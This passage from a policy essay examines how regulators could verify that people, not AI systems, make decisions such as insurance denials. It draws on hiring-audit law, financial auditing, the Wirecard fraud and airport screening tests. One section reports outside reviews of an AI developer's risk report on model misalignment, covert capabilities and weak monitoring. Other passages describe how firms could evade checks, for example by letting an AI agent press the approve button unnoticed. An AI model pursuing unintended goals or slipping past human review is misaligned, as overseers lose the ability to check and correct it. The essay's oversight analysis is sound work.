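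This kind of evidence doesn't require the accused state's cooperation, so it can reveal attacks that are missing from the records. But it works best when the machine does something that people clearly could not do. A commander who approves each target in twenty seconds slows the weapon enough to make it look human-controlled. Wreckage also tends to show what a drone could do, but a drone that could choose its own target may still have had an operator. This evidence is probably most useful for deciding which records to demand. Altmann lists implausibly fast reactions and oversized swarms as grounds for a challenge.

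### What happened in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit of each tool for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and notify candidates. This is much less than a decision record, because the audit compares how a tool treats groups and does not show who made each decision. But the law does test whether organizations disclose how they use AI when the law requires it and hardly anyone checks.

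For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, for up to thirty minutes each. They verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The law was only four months old, and the sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of as of early November 2024, which was still only 44 reports.

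The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers make this judgement themselves, so the law may cover only one of two firms that use the same tool.

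An employer with nothing on its website might use no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have an audit it prefers not to show. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. Of 386 ratios comparing how groups fared, only nine fell below 0.8, the traditional threshold for concern in American discrimination law. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. A bad ratio could help a plaintiff in a discrimination suit, while the fines for publishing nothing came to at most $547,500 a year. The law did have some effect, as one employer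 reported that it had complied by not using its tools for New York jobs.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found it "ineffective". The city had particular trouble finding violations where employers had disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city examined 32 companies and found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17. These figures imply that the city detected at most about 6 percent of the problems.

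Complaints did not make up for this, since the city received two in two years. The auditors made 12 test calls to complain, and the city routed three of them correctly. It has since agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But in August, City & State (2026) reported that another audit by the Comptroller had criticized the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual list had a record number of tools, which may be progress but does not show how many are missing.

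New York's law made the duty to disclose depend on how much the employer relies on the tool, which is close to what a delegation limit is meant to settle. An insurer that had to keep records only when its model "substantially" decided could exempt itself by saying that the model merely assists. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that scores or ranks candidates, however the employer claims to use it, and publishing the audits in one place. A delegation limit should go further and require a record of every denial, including those in which the insurer says AI played no part. The penalty for a missing record also has to be worse for the insurer than the embarrassment a record could cause, or its lawyers will advise against keeping records.

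### What the records cost

The insurer's records would describe the illnesses of many people and would attract thieves. Storing a reference to each document the clinician opened, instead of another copy, would reduce the damage from a leak. But it would not resolve the conflict between an inspector who wants the records kept for years and privacy rules that favor early deletion.

The same records amount to close surveillance of the clinicians. Managers could use the review times to press the slowest reviewers to hurry, which would defeat the purpose of the limit. They could also search the access logs to find out who had talked to a journalist. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but it doesn't restrict how employers use the logs. A delegation limit could forbid the insurer from using review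 times to set pay or targets.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, because the originals stay with the insurer until the regulator asks for them, and 200 random requests would expose less than 0.1 percent of a year's denials. Suppliers may be a bigger obstacle. Most New York employers that use hiring tools lease them, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the supplier's system. An insurer in the same position can't record the model version if the supplier changes the model without notice.

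The most predictable drawback is paperwork, and the EU gave a heavier compliance burden than expected as one reason for amending the AI Act. Software can fill in five of the six fields, all but the clinician's reasons. Writing those would take two minutes a case, or 8,000 hours a year on top of 40,000 hours of review, and many clinicians would have a model do it. Asking for reasons in a random one in twenty cases, just after the decision and without access to the model, would take only 400 hours a year and be more informative. A clinician who had read the file could answer from memory, while one who hadn't would have to open it, and the log would record when.

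## Choosing the auditors and giving them access

The insurer's decision records are of little use until they are checked by someone who knows what to look for and has no incentive to overlook problems. Financial auditors have the longest experience with this problem. Listed companies in most countries must have an outside accountant examine their accounts every year, and legislators have changed the rules on who hires that accountant and who checks the accountant's work, mostly after scandals.

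### Who appoints the auditor, and who pays

A company traditionally hires and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client. The energy trader Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and went bankrupt the following year after admitting that its accounts were wrong. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002, left companies paying their auditors but moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years.

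*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment that tested a more complete separation between auditors and the companies they audit. It took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat already required many factories to have a yearly environmental audit, for which they chose and paid a private firm to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator.

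Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two roughly equal groups. Factories in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. In the other group, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. A separate technical team later repeated the measurements at a random fifth of the sites (a back-check), and the auditors did not know which sites it would visit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-check readings.

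The team also took its own readings in the control group, where the old system still applied. Auditors there reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported 7 percent of factories as over the limit for particulates in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they too reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms.

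Emissions from factories in the treatment group also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between factories), with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The auditors had no new power to punish anyone, so it was apparently enough that the regulator would now see the real numbers. But the researchers changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

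A regulator could copy most of this for the insurer. It would keep a list of approved auditors, assign them by lot, pay them from a levy on all insurers, and redo one audit in five. Even that much checking is dangerous for an auditor who cheats often. If an auditor files ten false reports and every back-check of a false report exposes it, the chance of getting caught at least once is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

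The assumption about back-checks is the weak part. In Gujarat, the second team could repeat the measurement by putting its own probe into the same chimney. But a second auditor can't go back and observe whether a clinician spent ten minutes on a file last March, and would mostly read the same log as the first. Back-checks would therefore expose an auditor who lied about the log, but probably not one who believed a false log.

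Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Perhaps only a handful of firms could examine both an insurer's software and its clinical work. An auditor new to the company would also spend weeks learning how its systems fit together, though appointing each auditor for three or four years would make this less frequent. In the strike-approval case, armed forces would refuse inspectors without security clearance, leaving a treaty body few to choose from.

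### What managers sign

Sarbanes-Oxley also made executives personally responsible for the company's accounts. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have read each quarterly and annual report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material untruth. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have recently evaluated them. They must have told the auditor about serious weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them. Another section makes a willfully false certification a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

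The words "to their knowledge" let executives defend a false certification by saying they didn't know it was false. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried for false certification, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Certification probably does more good beforehand, by prompting executives to question their subordinates before they sign.

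Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Managers must assess these controls every year and publish the result. At larger companies the outside auditor must also test them and give a separate opinion. If either finds a "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement won't be prevented or caught, the company can't call its controls effective.

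A delegation limit could include versions of both sections. The insurer's chief medical officer would certify that a clinician had decided every denial, and an auditor would test the controls meant to ensure this, such as a screen that won't accept a decision until the patient's record has been open for a set time. The advantage is that the auditor can learn something about all 240,000 denials without reconstructing each one.

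An auditor who checks only that a clinician approved each denial would conclude that the control works, even if the clinicians approved denials without really reviewing them. Accountants face the same problem, because many financial controls consist of a manager looking over someone else's figures and signing. In a 2013 practice alert, staff at the American audit regulator warned that a signature by itself is little or no evidence that such a review works. The auditor has to find out what the manager looked at, what sort of discrepancy would have prompted a question, and whether the manager pursued the discrepancies that came up. An inspector of claims reviewers could use almost the same questions.

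### Evidence the company does not control

The German payments company Wirecard shows what happens when an auditor sees only what its client hands over. Wirecard joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2018. It said that in countries where it had no licence, partner companies processed card payments on its behalf and owed it commission. That commission was supposedly held in escrow by a trustee for Wirecard, and it made up much of the group's reported profit.

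The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. To check the money Wirecard said it had in escrow, EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. The *Financial Times* later reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not ask OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of the escrow money, to confirm the balance directly.

Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, had meanwhile collected internal documents about suspected forged contracts. The documents reached the *Financial Times*, where Dan McCrum had been writing sceptically about the company since 2015. The newspaper published the allegations in January 2019. BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against the journalists.

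More documents followed in October 2019, and Wirecard hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to clear its name. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business's revenue was real, or whether about €1 billion of the cash existed, because it hadn't received the evidence. By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June both banks said the account documents were fake. EY refused to sign the 2019 financial statements. Wirecard conceded that €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and within days it filed for insolvency. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years.

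EY's opinion on the cash depended on something it could have checked by writing to a bank. KPMG had less time and no duty to give an opinion on the accounts, but it got further by insisting on the evidence and reporting that it hadn't received it. Neither firm would have examined the partner business so closely in 2020 if a lawyer hadn't kept copies of documents and a newspaper hadn't been willing to print them.

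For the insurer, this is a reason to have a statute that lets the auditor gather evidence without relying on the company. The auditor should be able to run its own queries on the claims database, since the insurer can trim an extract before handing it over. The auditor should also be free to write to hospitals, the payroll provider and the model's supplier, and to talk to clinicians without a manager in the room. If evidence doesn't arrive by a set date, the auditor should have to report that as a finding, as KPMG did.

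### Who checks the auditor

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can inspect firms abroad only where governments cooperate, which China did not fully do until 2022. PCAOB inspectors review selected audits to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. If not, the PCAOB includes the case in Part I.A of a public report on the firm.

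Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* gives the latest rates, which the board published on 13 August 2026. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
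| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The 8 percent for the Big Four is about 20 of 256 audits. Smaller firms have tended to do worse. Thomson Reuters puts the rate across all inspected firms at 46 percent for 2023 and 39 percent for 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025.

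These figures show that trained professionals quite often sign without enough evidence, even though they know that an inspector may reopen their files. They don't mean that a third of BDO's clients had false accounts. The PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's financial statements are materially wrong. The board also picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the rates are a poor guide to the average audit.

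The Big Four may not have improved as much in one year as their results suggest. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the trend of earlier years would have brought the rate down to between 14 and 17 percent. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but the post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. A firm can challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, to review them. The law keeps both steps secret. The board dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but this year the dates were spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms contested their findings. The post describes this as speculation. Some of the improvement is probably real, since it began under the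 previous board, but outsiders can't tell how much.

The board has become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. According to the trade publication Canadian Accountant, the board lost 9 percent of its budget and about 5 percent of its staff over the past year, and it has set up a council to advise on changing its inspections. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million.

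A body that checks the auditors of delegation limits would face the same pressure, since insurers and AI companies have as many political allies as accountants do. Congress could at least make the pressure visible by requiring the body to publish each finding it dropped after a firm objected, along with the reason. Readers could then judge whether a sudden fall in the deficiency rate meant that audits had improved.

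### How often audits are what exposes a fraud

External audits rarely bring a fraud to light. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. Of the 1,921 cases in the 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations*, 43 percent came to light through a tip, 14 percent through an internal audit, 13 percent through management review and 3 percent through an external audit. More than four in five of the victim organizations had external audits, so a lack of audits doesn't explain the low figure. About half the tips came from employees, which helps explain why some regulators pay for tips.

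However, the survey covers only detected frauds, so 3 percent is not the chance that an audit catches a fraud. To estimate the share of all frauds that external audits expose first, one would have to multiply the 3 percent by the share of frauds that are ever detected, which nobody knows. If that share were one in three, external audits would have been the first to expose about 1 percent of all frauds, and tips about 14 percent. The figures also don't count frauds that people decided against because they expected an audit.

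The comparison is also somewhat unfair to auditors because the median loss in these cases was $145,000, and an audit of a large company's accounts isn't designed to find a theft that small. Nominal review at the insurer would be a large and continuous practice, more like Wirecard's missing cash than a clerk's padded expenses, so an audit aimed at it should do better than 3 percent. But the ACFE's figures are a good reason not to rely on audits alone, and to give auditors a way to receive tips.

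### Outside reviewers at AI companies

AI companies have started to let outsiders examine the safety of their models, but not who makes decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full system for auditing the developers of the most capable models. Auditors would examine the whole organization, including how it uses its own models internally and how it makes decisions about safety, because tests of a single model can miss risks that come from the company itself.

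Brundage and colleagues' main tool is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and also consider risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

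Depending on the level, access might extend to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Some auditors might see the most sensitive material only on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from the industry. They want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. They are less definite about payment, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay. Gujarat is the obvious place to start that work.

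The scale would also work for delegation limits. In a level 1 audit of the insurer, the auditor would read the insurer's own summary of its review times. At level 2, the auditor would query the database and interview clinicians. Ruling out deception would require showing that no second claims system exists and that the recording software doesn't falsify its records, which is as infeasible for an insurer as for an AI developer.

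METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done the most instructive reviews so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the developer's models posed little risk of catastrophe. It sets out part of the argument as numbered claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These claims give a reviewer definite statements to test, as a company's accounts do for an auditor.

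*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the report's section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

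Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

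Jurkovic and colleagues had only a longer version of Anthropic's own document. They could find gaps in its argument and identify the parts its conclusion depended on most, but they could not test whether the document was accurate or look for evidence that Anthropic had left out. An auditor with the same access at the insurer would read a well-written account of how clinicians review denials and could point out that it gave no figures for time per file, but would not learn that the clinicians had stopped opening the files.

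METR has since had much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the risk from July's models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a sharper conclusion than one would expect from reading the company's document alone.

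The public couldn't see much of the evidence behind the accompanying study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to interpret it. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Any law on delegation limits should give auditors the same right. The insurer will have good reasons to keep medical details and trade secrets out of a public report, but readers should at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

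Whether METR is independent enough is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR states on its website that AI companies have also given it free use of their models.

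METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's work, which a captive reviewer would be unlikely to do. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February 2026, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had based its finding about its model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. But Arthur Andersen also once had a reputation for rigor. Gyges's point about authority stands despite both sides' good behavior so far, because it concerns what Anthropic could do to a reviewer it disliked.

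### Where the accounting analogy breaks

Accountants have detailed standards for when to count a sale as revenue and how to value a loan, so two competent accountants will usually reach similar figures. AI safety has no comparable standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

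The objection has little force against a clear-cut rule such as the ten-minute minimum, but it applies fully to the duty of meaningful review. No professional body has said how many unread files make a violation material, or what a clinician should have noticed.

Double entry is harder to replace. Bookkeepers record every transaction in two places, so a company that invents a sale must also invent the cash or the unpaid bill that goes with it. That false asset stays in the accounts, growing as the fraud continues, until the company invents another entry to remove it or somebody asks to see it. Wirecard's €1.9 billion was an asset of this kind. A sham review leaves no false asset behind. If clinicians approved 240,000 drafts unread last year and the insurer has mailed the letters, nothing left over from those approvals has to match anything this year.

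Outside counterparties are the other great help to accountants, and they thin out quickly once the subject is a decision.

| Claim | Who outside the organization could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The company has €1 billion in the bank | The bank |
| A customer owes the company €5 million | The customer |
| The insurer denied this claim on 3 March | The hospital or the patient |
| This version of the model wrote the draft | The supplier, if the insurer rents the model |
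| The named clinician was working that day | A payroll company, perhaps |
| The clinician read the file and felt free to reject the draft | Nobody |

The clinician can answer the last question but works for the insurer, and may have signed thousands of denials that a truthful answer would cast doubt on. A bank has much less to lose by telling an auditor that an account doesn't exist.

Comparing the staff time a delegation limit requires with the hours on the payroll is the closest auditors can get to double-entry bookkeeping. The ten-minute minimum commits the insurer to paying for 40,000 hours of clinicians' work a year, so a payroll showing 4,000 would be inconsistent with it.

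## Inspecting how the work is done

An inspector can compare the payroll with the workload remotely, but has to visit the insurer to see what its clinicians do with a file. The inspector should first find out where denials come from, because the rest of the inspection depends on it. The inspector then follows a few cases through the office, compares them with the written procedure, tests what the software can do alone, and reads the documents that show what managers were paying for.

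### Finding the decisions and following them

For the first step, financial auditors use the top-down method set out in PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing internal controls. They start with the financial statements as a whole, narrow to the accounts where an error could matter, and ask of each one "what could go wrong?"

At the insurer, the inspector would start with every claim the company did not pay in full and work out how each group was handled. Most will have gone through the clinicians' queue. A filter may have rejected others for missing codes, and some may have gone to a subcontractor that handles dental work. Auditors following the standard also look closely at late or unusual entries and consider whether managers can override the controls. A manager who pushes through several thousand denials on the last day of the quarter would deserve the same attention.

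The map should also show who is responsible at each point. Gaube and colleagues offer a template that lists each person's tasks, authority, reporting lines and resources. They tried it on four uses of AI. In the hiring example, filling it in exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the oversight to the other.

The next step is what auditors call a walkthrough. UWorld's *Which of the following most accurately describes the process of a walkthrough?* explains to accountancy students that the auditor follows a transaction from its origin to its entry in the accounts, and may watch the work, question staff, read documents and repeat the checks along the way. At the insurer, the inspector might choose six cases, including a routine denial, a draft that a clinician rejected, and a denial that the insurer reversed on appeal. The inspector would then sit beside the clinician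 who handled each case and ask to see the work done again. If the demonstration takes fourteen minutes and the log shows two minutes for the original, the clinician would need to explain the difference. Six cases can reveal that a step is missing from the process altogether, but they are too few to show how often clinicians skip a step.

The inspector can also compare the walkthrough with the manual. The manual may require clinicians to open the patient's record first, while the screen puts the record three clicks away and the approve button beside the model's summary. Training slides, team chats and notes taped to monitors are often a better guide to the real procedure than the manual. Recent hires are often a better guide too, because they can still remember what their colleagues taught them in the first week.

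### What the software can do alone

The inspector should then find out whether the AI can issue a denial without anyone's approval. This mostly means listing the accounts that can change a claim's status to "denied" or release a letter, and checking which belong to software. In a test copy of the system, the inspector can also submit a draft that no clinician has approved and see whether the system releases a letter.

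Default settings need the same check. At the welfare ministry, payments stop after ten days unless an official objects, and an auditor would find this out in minutes by looking at the timer. The insurer might have a similar timer for overdue cases, or a button that approves a whole page of drafts at once.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a model only propose actions and that a separate system authorize them and record the rule that permitted each one. If the insurer's system works this way, the inspector can read the rules directly. If the model decides which cases need a clinician, the inspector would have to test its behavior case by case, and an update could change that behavior the next day. Permissions can change quickly too, so the inspector needs the history of changes as well as the current settings.

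A permissions check would miss an AI agent that a clinician had privately set up to click the approve button.

### What managers paid for

Contracts and budgets show what managers expected from the system before anyone asked them about compliance. The model's supplier may have promised in its contract to cut review time by 70 percent, or managers may have halved the budget for clinicians in the year the model arrived. Either would be hard to reconcile with ten minutes of review per denial, though neither would prove a violation.

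Performance targets can be more direct evidence. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If the insurer expects 100 denials from each clinician in an eight-hour day, a clinician has 4.8 minutes per denial and can't meet the target without breaking the rule. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, asks organizations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why. It also asks them to check the work of outside firms that review on their behalf.

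### The staffing calculation

Some of the most useful inspection methods are very simple. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nuclear inspectors rely heavily on counting things, measuring them with tape measures, and tipping cans of nuclear material to test their weight. Dividing the clinicians' working time by the number of denials is a similarly simple check.

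Suppose the insurer employs twelve clinicians to review denials, and each works 1,600 hours a year.

12 clinicians × 1,600 hours × 60 minutes = 1,152,000 minutes

1,152,000 minutes ÷ 240,000 denials = 4.8 minutes per denial

1,152,000 minutes ÷ 10 minutes = 115,200 denials

The clinicians could have given the required ten minutes to at most 115,200 of the 240,000 denials, so at least 124,800 broke the rule. If they divided their time evenly, every denial did. The true number is probably well above the minimum, because the calculation assumes that the clinicians spent no time in meetings or on claims they approved.

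For this calculation, the inspector needs only a headcount, the hours worked and the number of denials, not access to the model or to anyone's medical record. The calculation would reveal the violation even if the insurer's logs falsely showed ten minutes for every case.

Economists have applied the same idea to American doctors. Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, added up the time implied by the services doctors billed to Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. About 2,300 doctors had billed for more than 100 hours a week, or about 3 percent of those who billed for at least 20 hours.

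Matsumoto (2020), in a comment on the article, showed how such a calculation can mislead. Several doctors may share one procedure and each bill for it, and the full time is then counted for each of them. Some doctors who provided only the follow-up care after a cataract operation entered the number of days in the field for the number of services, so 90 days of follow-up looked like 90 operations. The estimated service times also contained errors. With corrected counts and times, the number of suspicious doctors fell by more than half. Fang and Gong (2020) replied that their own errors had made little difference. They accepted that the data overcounted some services but considered Matsumoto's estimate of the overcount noisy and biased.

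The insurer's case is easier in one respect, because the law sets the ten minutes and nobody has to estimate how long a review takes. The counts can still be wrong in several ways:

- **Outside reviewers.** The insurer may send some files to clinicians at another company. It would need another 20,800 hours of review, or thirteen full-time people, and should have invoices for them.
- **Batch decisions.** One hospital stay can produce several denials, which a clinician might properly decide together. If each file contained an average of 2.1 denials, twelve clinicians would be enough. The limit should therefore state whether the ten minutes apply to a file or to each denial.
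- **Wrong headcount.** Twelve may be the number in December, after eighteen others left in the summer. Overtime is a less likely explanation, since each of the twelve would have to work 64 hours a week all year.

An insurer can also hide a violation by padding the headcount with clinicians who spend most of their time on other work. And the calculation can only detect a shortage of time. Twenty-five clinicians would have enough hours to review all 240,000 denials, but they might spend those hours waiting for a timer to run out instead of reviewing the cases.

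### Testing whether reviewers use their judgement

Review times can expose clinicians who wait out the timer instead of reading. A 300-page file should take longer to read than a three-page one, so a clinician who spends ten minutes and a few seconds on every file is probably just waiting for the timer to end.

Override rates, the share of the AI's drafts that reviewers reject, are harder to interpret. Suppose the clinicians reject 1,200 drafts a year, or 0.5 percent. As with the match rate in the SCHUFA case, this could mean that the model is very good or that the review is empty. If the clinicians reject only drafts that are wrong, then

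rejected drafts = wrong drafts × share of wrong drafts caught.

An inspector can add cases with a known error to the queue and measure what share of them is caught. The table shows how 100 of these cases would distinguish between the two explanations.

| | Good model, attentive clinicians | Worse model, inattentive clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong drafts caught | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong drafts in a year | 1,333 | 12,000 |
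| Drafts rejected | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Wrong denials sent to patients | 133 | 10,800 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | About 90 | About 10 |

Chance could move the last row by six or seven cases either way, far too few to confuse the two. The planted errors need to be about as hard to spot as the model's real ones. If they are easier, the clinicians will look more attentive than they are, and the inspector will underestimate the number of wrong denials. Some planted drafts should also be correct, to catch clinicians who have started rejecting drafts at random.

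### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used planted tests for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they spot something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. Airports typically do this with 1 to 4 percent of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many of the planted images.

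*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether these tests measure screeners' ability to detect real threats. The researchers analyzed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the same screeners' results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

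Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had nearly one and a half times the average screener's odds of finding the real item in a covert test. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so their larger sample matters.

About 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images over a six-month period. Screeners became hard to tell apart as average scores rose to around 90 percent, and by the last six months even the rough comparison took 189 images. The screeners may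 have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images.

Screeners may recognize some planted images as tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with the threat in a bag. Buser and colleagues found that screeners scored higher on planted images than in covert tests, so a score of 90 percent on planted images doesn't mean that a screener would find 90 percent of real threats. Officers also eventually learn to spot the methods used in covert tests, and the testers have to invent harder ones, according to *Covert Testing*, a page from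 the American airport security agency archived in 2012.

Planted tests also change the behavior they measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely turn up, and airports plant fake threats partly to keep screeners alert. This is mostly an advantage for the insurer, since a clinician who expects a few wrong drafts every week has a reason to read all of them. But the results apply only while the tests continue, because clinicians may become careless if the tests stop.

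If the airport figures were a fair guide, the insurer's inspector would need 100 planted cases per clinician every six months, or 2,400 a year for twelve clinicians. Those cases would make up 1 percent of the workload and, at ten minutes each, take 400 hours a year. A total of 100 or 200 cases would be enough to judge the office as a whole.

Planted cases are harder to make for claims than for baggage. The inspector could start from old denials that the insurer reversed on appeal, since the right answer is known, and change the identifying details. The file needs a plausible medical history and policy number, or the clinicians will recognize it as a test. Someone also has to stop the resulting letter before it reaches a hospital. The ICO suggests that organizations run a similar exercise themselves, which it calls "mystery shopping", but an insurer that plants its own cases can warn its staff.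 An insurer could also pass the test by using a second model to flag the first one's errors for the clinicians. The inspector would then learn that the process catches mistakes, but not whether a person does.

In the strike-approval case, nobody should plant a false target in a live operation. An inspector could ask for planted targets in exercises, but a commander who knows that no one will die may review them differently.

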